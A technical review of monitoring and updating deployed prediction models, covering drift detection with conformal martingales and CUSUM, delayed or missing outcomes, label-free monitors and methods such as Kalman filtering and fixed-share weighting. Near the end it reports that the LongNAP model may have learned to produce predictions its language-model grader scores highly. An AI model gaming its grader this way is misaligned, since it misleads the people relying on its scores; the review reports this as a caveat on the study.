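| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | 88 | 222 | 720 |

With the score in the bottom right corner, at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm on the red wines. The fastest score, with a median of 29, was the distance from a wine to the most similar wine in the training set. This distance doesn't depend on the prediction or the true quality, so it would raise an alarm just as quickly if the model predicted red wines perfectly.

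These stakes suffer from dilution too. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, a million observations without a change reduced the median stake to $10^{-1720}$. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues had earlier kept the logarithm of the stake from falling below zero, as in CUSUM, in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017). This shortened the delay but lost the guarantee from Ville's inequality. Vovk and colleagues use the same CUSUM rule and a version with a sum, and cite a proof that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least the threshold. The actual number varies widely. With a threshold of one million, the version with a sum raised its false alarms after 1.125 million observations on average, but a quarter of them came within the first 320,000.

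Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for a sequence predictor. The predictor learns from the order of events, and errors that come in runs or follow a daily cycle aren't exchangeable even if nothing has changed. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in shuffled batches. Each batch must cover at least one whole cycle, and shuffling whole cases would keep the steps of each case together.

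### Any change or a harmful one?

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that a conformal martingale measures whether the data have changed, not whether the model has become unacceptably bad. They simulated two slow drifts with the two-class example. In one, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, which by their formula raised the error rate from 9% to 18%, roughly the limit. In the other, the share rose from 50% to 85% and the error rate from 19% to 29%. The martingales behaved similarly in both, although their scores depended on how well the model predicted the true class.

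The martingales couldn't detect the shift if it was already present when monitoring began. Every observation then came from the same distribution, so the data were exchangeable, even though the error rate was twice what it had been at release. A monitor that compares the deployed risk with the risk at release can detect such a shift. The martingales can detect a later change only for a limited time. As new observations accumulate, they become the standard for comparison, their ranks become uniform again and the stake stops growing.

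Vovk and colleagues have a partial answer. If the score uses both the prediction and the outcome, a change in the inputs that the model handles well shouldn't trigger an alarm. In their wine test, the stakes grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy fell the most. But their method doesn't let an owner specify a tolerance of 0.05. Given enough data, a test for any change can raise an alarm when the error rate rises from 0.18 to 0.20 or falls to 0.10, and the owner in the running example wants neither alarm.

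Tests for any change are useful when falling accuracy isn't the only concern. Farran monitors whether the relation between predicted probabilities and outcomes stays stable, because a model can become overconfident without making more errors. The monitor starts a new bet at every event and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. On simulated streams, it detected changes about as often as the best of seven common detectors at their default settings, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the inputs. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests for an even narrower change. It uses restarted bets to check whether a credit model still separates risky loans from safe ones to the right degree, and ignores changes in the overall default rate.

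### How fast can a test for any change be?

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that standard conformal martingales can be extremely slow to detect a change. In one of their examples, if the change comes after a long period without a false alarm, the delay is almost certain to exceed about 9% of that period. A change after a million observations would then take at least about 90,000 more to detect, even though the bet was chosen to suit the change. The CUSUM and sum versions can have delays that grow with the square root of the average run length instead of its logarithm. This happens in an example where the bet gains from high ranks but the change makes middling ranks more common.

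Their own method therefore starts a new bet at every observation and also learns which ranks to bet on. It divides the stream into short blocks and counts how often each range of ranks occurred in the previous block. The ranges that were most common then receive the highest scores in the next block. Because the scores depend only on earlier ranks, the new ranks are still uniform if nothing has changed, and the guarantee survives. For a change after $T$ observations, the delay is approximately

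$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})}$$

if the owner limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and $\ln\gamma$ replaces $\ln T$ if the owner requires an average run length of $\gamma$. They prove that no method can do better to a first approximation, even one designed for the two distributions in question. The proof assumes independent observations and a single sudden change that comes late. Some such restriction is unavoidable. If a change comes after 50 observations, the stream is hard to distinguish from an unchanged one that began with 50 odd observations.

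This result is about very long streams. With the block and range sizes that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas specify, the method would use a single range, and so learn nothing, until the stream was longer than about $10^{111}$ observations. Other sizes would keep the false-alarm guarantee, but the proof of the delay doesn't automatically cover them.

Their simulations test only the restarts, with a fixed score. The average of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the allowed chance of a false alarm was 5%. When the change came after 2,000 observations, the restarted method detected it in all 50 streams, with a median delay of 34.5 observations. The version without restarts did not detect it in any stream within 10,000 observations. When the change came after only 250 observations, the restarted method detected it in 28% of streams within the 1,250 observations that remained.

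An owner who monitors errors benefits mainly from the restarts. A harmful change makes high losses more common, so the owner knows in advance which way to bet and has little need to learn it from the data.

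## What can be detected when the true outcomes arrive late or never?

All the detectors described so far need to know whether each prediction was right. The next event usually shows this immediately, but it takes longer to find out when the model predicts further ahead or when somebody has to establish the outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of card payments, where fraud is often discovered only when customers report it days or weeks later. Some outcomes never arrive, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls infinite latency. For instance, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

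### When acting on a prediction hides the outcome

Prati and de Faria describe the availability of outcomes with one formula:

$$O_k(t) = \mathbf{1}[k + \Delta_k \le t] \times A_k$$

The owner can score prediction $k$ at time $t$ if $O_k(t)$ is 1. This requires that the label delay $\Delta_k$ has passed and that $A_k$ is 1, meaning that someone eventually supplies the outcome. If neither the delay nor $A_k$ depends on the prediction or the outcome, the known errors are a representative sample of all errors, though older and perhaps fewer. If the prediction determines $A_k$, the sample is biased.

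Suppose a model flags 10% of expense claims as fraudulent and the company rejects them all without checking, so only the model's predictions on the other 90% can be scored. If the share of honest claims among the flagged ones rises from 20% to 60%, the model's true error rate rises by 4 percentage points, but the recorded errors don't change. Preventing a predicted event can also make a correct prediction count as an error. If a security model correctly predicts an attack and the firm blocks it, the log contains no attack to match the prediction.

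The remedy is to check a random sample of the hidden cases. If the company investigates a random 5% of the flagged claims and gives each investigated claim twenty times the normal weight, the average error is correct in expectation. The estimate will be noisy, because 1,000 claims produce only about five of these checks.

Prati and de Faria fill the remaining gaps with the model's own probabilities. If the model predicted "paid" with probability 0.7, the owner provisionally counts 0.7 of a correct prediction and 0.3 of a wrong one, then replaces the entry when the outcome arrives. The owner first has to calibrate the probabilities on known outcomes, so that events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. In their tests, this recovered recall (the share of a class's true cases that the model finds) in some real settings, but only partly corrected precision and other measures. The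 method also can't reveal a recent change in the rule, because the calibration still reflects the old one.

### Why some changes are undetectable without outcomes

A monitor without outcomes can use only the inputs and whatever follows from them, including the model's predictions and its confidence. Suppose the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ have the same distribution as before, and only the rule that links them to outcomes has changed. Then everything the monitor calculates also has the same distribution as before, so

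$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{alarm}) = P_{\text{before}}(\text{alarm})$$

The chance of detecting the change is therefore no higher than the chance of a false alarm, no matter how bad the predictions have become, how much data is available, or which method is used.

Solozobov illustrated this with 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple model trained on the first 30 days scored payments from the next five 30-day periods, while a monitor combined signs of change in the inputs, the predictions and the model's uncertainty into one score. Adding noise to three input features changed the monitor's score in all five periods. Relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate, until the fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last period, did not change the monitor's score in any period.

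The second result was certain in advance, because the inputs were identical. The first is less impressive than it looks, because Solozobov counted a change as detected if the score differed from that of the same period without noise, and live monitoring has no noise-free version to compare against. The noise also did not lower the model's F1 score in the first period, which was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without it.

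In a sequence, each event becomes part of the input for later predictions. The probability of a longer history is the probability of the shorter history times the probability of the next event given that history, so a change in how events follow one another soon changes which histories occur. Suppose a model predicts, when a claim is submitted, whether the company will eventually pay it, which takes weeks to find out. If the company starts requiring a second approval, histories with two approvals in a row will appear long before the first of these claims is settled.

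A monitor has to look at events in combination to find such traces. Suppose A and B are equally common, C always follows A, and D always follows B. If the company swaps the two rules, C and D remain as frequent as before, and only the pairs change. Some changes, such as an undiscovered fraud, may leave no trace in the payment record at all. If the model also makes shorter-range forecasts, these can give an earlier warning. The owner of a week-ahead demand model can score its day-ahead forecasts six days sooner, although they may stay accurate when the week-ahead ones don't.

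### Changes in inputs and predictions

The simplest substitute for errors is a comparison of recent inputs or predictions with those from a reference period. Solozobov reports that financial firms commonly use the population stability index for this and treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. With $q_i$ and $p_i$ as the old and new shares of category $i$, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

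This method assumes that a change in the data makes the model worse. In the earlier example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of one class fell from 70% to 30%, but the model still separated the classes well. If its predictions shifted by the same amount, the index would be 0.68, more than three times the usual limit, although the model needs no repair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that statistical tests on inputs have the same flaw and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

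### The model's own confidence

A calibrated model's average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so an owner can estimate accuracy without any outcomes. The estimate fails when the rule changes. For example, the earlier model that always gives event A a probability of 0.9 has an estimated accuracy of 0.9, and the estimate stays there even if A's true probability falls to 0.7. Solozobov notes that these estimates are typically too optimistic after such a change.

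The PU-index (PU stands for prediction uncertainty) requires the true outcome, so it doesn't help while outcomes are missing. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as one minus the probability that the model gave to the event that occurred. A correct prediction made with probability 0.9 has an index of 0.1, and one made with probability 0.6 has an index of 0.4. The index can therefore rise as a model becomes less sure of its correct predictions, even before the model makes more errors.

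Their detector sorts correct predictions into bins by index, puts all wrong predictions into a single separate bin, and uses a chi-square test to compare older and newer data at every possible split. It would miss the earlier change in which a company starts to return claims it used to reject, because "Approved" is still right 82% of the time, with the same confidence, and the other 18% are all in the bin for wrong predictions. The average index would rise from about 0.30 to 0.33, but the detector discards that information.

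Lu and colleagues judged the detector by the accuracy of models that learned continuously or retrained after its alarms. With continuous learning, the detector came first in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven common detectors. This is indirect evidence, since better detection doesn't always produce better models. On the Electricity stream, the best accuracy with the detector was 77.3%, while repeating the last label scores 85.3%.

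### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the old data equally well may disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong where they disagree. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called D3M on this assumption. They train the last layer of a neural network as a probability distribution over possible layers. They draw many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and record the highest rate of disagreement with the network's own predictions. The monitor raises an alarm if this rate is higher on new inputs than on 90% of samples from held-out data.

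Here is how often it detected shifts that were known to be harmful:

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Newly collected photographs | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Fifty inputs is far fewer than the hundreds of outcomes that CUSUM needs in the running example, but these shifts affected the whole sample at once. The heart-disease results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at 50 inputs. In a more realistic test, the model predicted whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed in the years after training, and the monitor raised few false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on adults up to age 52 and applied it to older patients, accuracy fell and the monitor detected the drop.

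Models can also disagree when the deployed model has not lost accuracy. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes inputs that move to a region where the deployed model is still right but other models that fit the old data are wrong. In the paper's tests on batches of 1,000 records without any shift, Detectron, an older disagreement method, raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 cases. The tests did not include D3M.

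### A second model that predicts errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first model's error from the input alone. In their main tests, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so they use it only to separate probable large errors from small ones. On held-out data, they choose a cutoff for the estimated error such that no more than about 20% of the cases above it have small errors. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm when a time-uniform test shows that this share has increased.

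The limit on false alarms holds only if cases with small errors are above the cutoff no more often than they were in the held-out data. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time, but when it didn't, the excess was often less than one percentage point.

They created shifts by removing certain kinds of record from the training data and gradually bringing them back after deployment. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the same test detected using the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. They also trained income models on 2014 data from single American states and applied them to other states and years. There the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, it raised its alarms about 430 records after the shift. Any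 increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably small. In other missed shifts, people with the same characteristics may have had different incomes than in the original state, a change in the rule that the second model can't detect.

In the earlier example of routine and unusual histories, suppose the error rate rises from 0.18 to 0.30 because unusual histories grow from 20% to half of the stream. If the second model recognises them perfectly, a CUSUM on their share, with the usual threshold of 9.21, raises an alarm after about 41 events, compared with 217 for a CUSUM on the errors. However, an update may not fix this problem. If the error rate rises instead because the rule for routine histories changes, the share of unusual histories stays at 20%, so monitoring it doesn't reveal the change, even though an update would probably fix it.

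### Buying a few labels

Only outcomes can reveal a pure change in the rule, but an owner doesn't need all of them. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a detector that needs expert labels for less than 1% of the data. It groups the latest 1,000 records into clusters of similar inputs, and experts label one record per cluster, about ten in all. CDSeer keeps the 15 most recent labels and spreads them to similar unlabelled records. It then trains an "inspector" model on these records and uses Page–Hinkley to monitor how often the deployed model and the inspector disagree.

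The first three streams in this table have known changes:

| Stream | Share of alarms correct | Share of changes found | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router congestion | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA (synthetic) | 62% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine (synthetic) | 48% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Electricity | 30% | 73% | 0.6% |
| Rainfall | 15% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Google computing jobs | 18% | 36% | 0.8% |

The router data came from the telecommunications company Ericsson, and equipment upgrades had changed the rule twice without changing the inputs. An earlier method, ECHO, also found both changes, but it needed labels for 48% of the records, and only 14% of its alarms were correct. Two changes are too few for a precise estimate, and the results depended on the window size. With a window of 500 records instead of 1,000, all of CDSeer's alarms were correct, but it found only 60% of the changes, averaged over five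 runs.

Nobody knows the true changes in the last three streams. Pham and colleagues instead used as a reference the alarms that Page–Hinkley raised when it had access to all labels and the model was never retrained. When they ran Page–Hinkley again and retrained the model after each alarm, only 58% to 69% of its alarms matched the reference alarms. Some of CDSeer's apparent false alarms may therefore have been real changes.

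CDSeer relies on similar inputs having the same outcome, so it can miss a change that affects only some of the records in a cluster. Its 15 stored labels can also leave out rare events. If fraud referrals make up 1% of steps and don't form their own cluster, there is an 86% chance that the stored labels include none.

Choosing labels at random requires no such assumption but takes longer. If the owner of the running example scores a random 0.6% of predictions, collecting the 217 outcomes that CUSUM needs takes about 36,000 events. It may be more efficient to keep a small random audit running and collect many more labels when a label-free monitor raises an alarm. The extra labels show whether the change is harmful, and the audit can eventually detect changes in the rule that the monitor misses.

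### How much the label delay adds

According to *DT-GOL* (2026), detectors fail to detect drift when labels are very late. For a frozen model this is too pessimistic. If every outcome arrives exactly 10,000 events late, the detector receives the same error stream 10,000 events later. It has the same false alarm rate and raises the same alarms, so the label delay simply adds to the detection delay. These are the results for the running example, with a CUSUM threshold of 9.21 throughout:

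| Outcomes available | Events from change to alarm | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All, at once | 217 | 26 |
| All, 1,000 events late | 1,217 | 146 |
| All, 10,000 events late | 10,217 | 1,226 |
| Random 10%, at once | about 2,170 | about 260 |
| Random 10%, 10,000 events late | about 12,170 | about 1,460 |

When only a tenth of the outcomes arrive, there are also fewer false alarms per event. An owner who wants no more than one false alarm per 10,000 events on average can lower the threshold to 6.91, which shortens the delay in the fourth row to about 1,630 events. A better detector helps little when the label delay is long. If labels arrive 10,000 events late, even a detector that needed no evidence would shorten the wait by only 2%.

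A change can also be over before the first evidence of it arrives. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the length of the drift and calls a ratio of 0.25 safe, 1 borderline and 2 unsafe. The study is about training on late labels, but the ratio is also useful for detection. In the earlier example of slow drift, the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30 over 10,000 events, and a CUSUM designed for that slope needed about 3,900 events to raise an alarm. With a label delay of 2,500 events (a ratio of 0.25), the alarm comes after about 6,400 events, when the error rate is 0.257. With a delay of 10,000 (a ratio of 1), it comes after about 13,900, well after the rise has ended. By then the predictor has made about 1,070 extra errors, compared with about 90 if there were no delay.

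Delays that vary are harmless if they don't depend on the outcome. If a random half of the outcomes arrive immediately, the owner can get an alarm from those after about 430 events. But customers may report errors immediately, while correct predictions count as confirmed only after a month without complaints. A CUSUM that scores outcomes in order of arrival would receive only errors at first, and would raise a false alarm after 19 of them. The owner can avoid this by waiting until all outcomes for a given day are known and scoring that day's predictions in their original order.

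The alternative is to extrapolate from early reports. Solozobov lists this among seven kinds of substitute but leaves it and three others untested. If customers normally report 40% of frauds within a week, the owner can divide the first week's reports by 0.4 to estimate the total. This works only while the speed of reporting stays the same. If a new phone app raises the share to 60% while fraud stays constant, the estimate will be 50% too high.

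## What ways are there to update a sequence predictor?

Updating a predictor means giving recent events more influence over its predictions. Recent events reflect current behaviour, but there are few of them, so a predictor that relies heavily on them also learns chance patterns. Every common method has a setting that balances adapting quickly against avoiding chance patterns, such as a window length, a step size or a number of training steps.

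### Sliding windows and forgetting factors

The simplest method is to retrain at intervals on a sliding window of the latest events. This takes very little computation for a table of counts, because the program only has to add each new event and subtract the one that has just left the window. A neural network has to be trained on the whole window again.

Exponential forgetting lets old events fade instead of dropping them all at once. In a table of counts, the program multiplies all existing counts by $1-\eta$ before it adds a new event, so it doesn't need to store past events. For forecasts of a quantity $y$ from inputs $x$, Obst and colleagues write the method as a weighted least-squares problem:

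$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} e^{-\mu(t-s)}\big(y_s - \theta^\top f(x_s)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta$ contains the model's coefficients, and each step into the past multiplies an observation's weight by $e^{-\mu}$, which corresponds to $1-\eta$. The value of $\mu$ was chosen by testing candidates on the last year of the training data. A value that works best in a calm year will probably make the model adapt too slowly after a sudden change.

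A sequence predictor learns a separate rule for each kind of history, so a window of recent events may hold too few examples of rare histories. If a history makes up 1% of the stream, a window of 1,000 events contains only about ten examples of it. The program can instead phase out the old examples in each row of the table only when that row's history occurs. Rare histories then keep enough examples, but some of those examples may be very old.

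### Speed against noise

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a running average. Suppose a predictor estimates the share of expense claims that need a second approval. After each claim, it moves its estimate $m$ towards the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the claim needed a second approval and 0 if not. The step size $\eta$ is the fraction of the distance it moves:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \eta\,(x_t - m_{t-1})$$

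If the true share jumps to a new value, each update multiplies the expected gap between the estimate and the truth by $1-\eta$. After $n$ events, $(1-\eta)^n$ of the gap is left. But the estimate also keeps reacting to chance. If single outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the estimate settles where the noise that each update adds replaces the noise that it removes:

$$V = (1-\eta)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2$$

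| Step size | Events until a tenth of the gap is left | Variance of the estimate, as a share of $\sigma^2$ | Sliding window with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 45 | 2.6% | 39 events |
| 0.01 | about 229 | 0.5% | 199 events |

The smaller step size adapts about five times more slowly and has about a fifth of the variance. The choice between a window and a forgetting factor matters much less. Ten events after a jump, a window of 39 events has closed 26% of the gap, compared with 40% for a forgetting factor with a step size of 0.05. After 39 events, the window has closed the whole gap, while the forgetting factor has closed 86% of it.

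The best step size depends on how large the jumps are and how often they happen. If the share jumps by $\Delta$ every $T$ events, the squared error due to lag and noise adds up over one such period to

$$\frac{1}{2-\eta}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\eta} + T\sigma^2\eta\right)$$

This is smallest when $\eta^2/(1-\eta) = \Delta^2/(T\sigma^2)$, so the best step size is roughly $\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$. For a share that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.4. The best step size is then about 0.05 if the share jumps every 900 claims, and about 0.01 if it jumps every 22,500. The owner usually doesn't know in advance how often behaviour will change, so some methods learn the step size or try several at once.

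### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter calculates a new step size for every observation from how uncertain the current estimate is. Obst and colleagues used it to adapt forecasts of French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown. They kept the model's learned curves for temperature, season and other inputs, and let only ten coefficients change. These rescale the curves and shift the overall level. The filter assumes that the coefficients drift at random:

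$$y_t = \theta_t^\top f_t + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \text{noise of covariance } Q$$

Here $f_t$ contains the values of the curves at time $t$. The filter stores an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ and its covariance $P_t$, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The prediction step calculates a forecast and its variance:

$$\hat y_t = \hat\theta_t^\top f_t, \qquad S_t = f_t^\top P_t f_t + \sigma^2$$

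When the true demand is known, the correction step moves the coefficients in proportion to the forecast error. The gain $K_t$ determines how far:

$$K_t = \frac{P_t f_t}{S_t}, \qquad \hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K_t\,(y_t - \hat y_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = P_t - K_t f_t^\top P_t + Q$$

Suppose a filter tracks a single coefficient, the ratio of actual to normal demand. The estimate is 1.00 with a variance of 0.0001, and the noise variance is 0.0004, so the gain is 0.2. If demand is then 0.90 of normal, the estimate falls to 0.98. With $Q = 0.00002$, the variance returns to 0.0001 after each correction and the gain stays at 0.2, so the filter is identical to a running average with that step size. If $Q$ were 0, the gain would keep shrinking and the filter would gradually stop learning. In general, the gain for a single coefficient settles where $\eta^2/(1-\eta) = Q/\sigma^2$. This is the same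 condition as for jumps, with $Q$ as the average squared change per event.

The filter can also use outside information. Obst and colleagues knew when the lockdown began, so they used a much larger $Q$ for that step. In the example, adding 0.01 to the variance raises the gain to 0.96, and a single observation of 0.90 moves the estimate to 0.904. A detector's alarm could trigger the same adjustment when nobody knows the date of a change in advance.

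The results depend heavily on $Q$, which is hard to choose. Obst and colleagues considered 31 values for each of ten coefficients, or about $8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, so they changed one value at a time. This search took fewer than 10,000 evaluations but may have missed the best combination.

### Fine-tuning on recent events

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's parameters and takes a limited number of training steps on recent events. Each step moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

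$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - a\,\nabla L_{\text{recent}}(\beta)$$

The number of steps $K$ controls how far the model moves away from what it learned before. In a linear model trained on half the squared error, $K$ steps with step size $a$ leave a fraction $(1-a\lambda)^K$ of the gap between the old parameters and those that best fit the recent events, along a direction where the recent loss has curvature $\lambda$. The curvature is higher in directions where the recent events give stronger evidence about the parameters.

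Obst and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 steps, with a step size of about $0.4/\lambda_{\max}$ if the smallest curvature is close to zero. With that step size, 50 steps close almost all of the gap in the direction of highest curvature, but 98% of the gap remains in a direction with a thousandth of that curvature. Fine-tuning therefore adopts the new behaviour where recent events are informative and keeps the old behaviour elsewhere. This suits small amounts of new data, but it can leave the model with a mixture of old and new rules. For neural networks, the formula is at best an approximation near the starting point.

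Fine-tuning can start from the original model each time or from the latest update. Obst and colleagues always restart from the original coefficients and use all the data collected in the new period, so a bad update doesn't affect later ones. Continuing from the latest update takes less work, but errors can accumulate.

### Weighting several predictors

An owner who is unsure which window or step size is best can run several predictors and average their forecasts, with weights based on past performance. The usual rule reduces a predictor's weight $p_i$ according to its latest loss $\ell_i$, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

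$$v_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-\beta \ell_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\beta \ell_j}}$$

With logarithmic loss and $\beta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. It works well if one predictor is always best, but it adapts slowly when the best one changes. Suppose predictors A and B start with equal weights, and A assigns each observed event twice the probability that B does. After 100 events, B's weight is $2^{-100}$ times A's. If B then becomes the better predictor by the same factor, it takes another 100 events for its weight to equal A's.

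Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with the fixed-share rule. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, analyse, each of the $d$ predictors gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight after every event, and all of them receive equal parts of the total:

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{d}$$

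With two predictors and $\alpha = 0.01$, no weight can fall below 0.005. In the example, B then overtakes A seven events after the change instead of 100. However, poor predictors always keep some influence. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary Bayesian mixture and $\alpha = 1$ keeps the weights of all predictors equal forever.

Fixed share gives a predictor that was good last month the same share of redistributed weight as one that was never good. To handle recurring behaviour, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, distribute this weight according to past weights instead. A predictor that did well last holiday season then starts from a higher weight when the holidays return. In their loss bounds, this reduces the term for identifying the right predictor but roughly doubles the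 term for locating each switch. If the stream switches between two behaviours every 500 events, the bounds are better than fixed share's only with more than about 1,000 predictors. Actual losses can be well below the bounds, so the method may still help with fewer predictors.

No weighting rule can help if none of the predictors suits the new behaviour, so an owner can include models trained on windows of different lengths, a frozen copy of the original and models from earlier seasons. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, makes random changes to the parameters of many copies of a model, hoping that one copy will suit whatever comes next. In tests on artificial linear problems, the best model after the behaviour changed was one of the altered copies about 80% of the time. This result may not carry over to large neural networks, which have so many parameters that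 a random change is much less likely to help.

### What online-learning theory guarantees

Online-learning theory measures an updating method by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of a comparator chosen with hindsight. To allow for change, the comparator can itself vary over time. If the method uses parameters $x_t$, the comparator uses $u_t$ and $f_t$ is the loss at time $t$, the dynamic regret is

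$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t)$$

Fixed share has a particularly strong guarantee for logarithmic loss. If the best predictor switches $k$ times in $T$ events, Herbster and Warmuth's bound on the extra loss is of order $k\log d + k\log(T/k)$. The first term is the extra loss from identifying each new predictor, and the second is the extra loss from locating the switches. With three predictors and ten switches in 10,000 events, the bound is about 81, or 0.008 per event. The owner needs to know the number of switches to set $\alpha$, but *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) avoids this by setting $\alpha$ to $1/t$ at event $t$, which raises the bound only to about 104.

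For other losses between 0 and 1, such as the 0-1 loss, the guarantee is weaker. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T(k+1)}{2}\left(\ln d + \ln\frac{eT}{k+1}\right)}$$

if the owner sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ optimally. With three predictors and one switch in 10,000 events, this allows up to 326 extra errors on average, or 0.033 per event. With ten switches it allows 700, or 0.070 per event, which is more than the tolerance of 0.05 in the running example. They also cover gradual change by replacing the number of switches with the total variation of the comparator's weights. If the best mixture of two predictors moves from 60:40 to 50:50, that counts as a tenth of a switch.

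When a model's own parameters change, the corresponding measure is the path length $P_T$, the total distance that the comparator's parameters travel. According to *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018), no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. Ordinary gradient descent achieves this order with a step size proportional to $\sqrt{(1+P_T)/T}$, which grows with the amount of change, like the best step size for the running average. Since $P_T$ is unknown, the paper proposes running gradient descent with several step sizes at once and weighting the results by performance. In the version in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), each step size is twice the previous one, and nine are enough for 10,000 events.

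These guarantees are weak when the best parameters change substantially at every event, because $P_T$ then grows as fast as $T$ and the bound allows a large extra loss per event forever. Regret can also be small when the loss is large, because the comparator may predict poorly too. Because a frozen model is one of the possible comparators, a low regret only limits how much worse updating can be than leaving the model unchanged. The bounds for gradient descent also assume a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, but the guarantees for weighting several networks' predictions still hold.

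### Changing what the model reads

Some models can adapt without changing their parameters. A tabular foundation model, for example, is a network trained in advance on many tables. Its input includes a context, which is a set of labelled examples from the current task, and replacing those examples changes its predictions immediately.

*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAIL that decides when to replace the context and which examples to put in the new one. Between replacements, SAIL reuses a stored copy of the model's internal calculations on the context, which saves much of the computation. It sorts labelled records into small clusters of similar records with the same outcome. Each cluster's weight grows when it receives a record and otherwise decays exponentially. When the distribution of weights has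 changed enough since the last replacement, SAIL builds a new context from the most recently active clusters, with one real record for each.

SAIL also runs ADWIN on the model's errors. After an alarm, it estimates when the change began and rebuilds both the clusters and the context from the records since then. If there are fewer than 200, it adds older ones, so a context built soon after a sudden change can still contain examples of the old behaviour.

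Neves and colleagues tested SAIL on 12 streams chosen from 80. In one configuration, using all available records gave an accuracy of 84.5% and took 120 milliseconds per prediction. Using one record per cluster lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and the time by 54%. With a limit of 2,000 clusters, accuracy was 1.0 point lower than with all records, and the time fell by 80%. In tests with ordinary sliding windows, accuracy first improved with the size of the window, then levelled off and could fall as older records became less representative. How often the system replaced the context affected accuracy more than the size of the context did.

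The model can also search a growing memory for relevant examples. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongNAP, which predicts a person's next eight actions on a phone from the last 16. LongNAP first writes a short note about what the person seems to be doing and uses it to search a memory of earlier notes and observations. It then revises the note using what it found, predicts the next actions and adds the revised note to the memory.

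They trained a separate model for each of 20 people on two weeks of phone use and tested it on the fourth week. A language model rated how closely the predicted actions matched the real ones, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| LongNAP's base model, fine-tuned on the person's actions | 0.21 |
| LongNAP's base model without training | 0.18 |

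Only 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, the level at which most of the actions match. The language model that scored the predictions also supplied the training signal, so LongNAP may have learned to produce predictions that model scores highly. However, two of the researchers compared predictions themselves and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of the comparisons that included it.

The memory accounts for part of the improvement. In tests on five people, removing the memory search lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.32, but made almost no difference for two of them. The test removed the whole memory, so it is unclear how much the most recent entries contributed, which is what matters for adapting to change.

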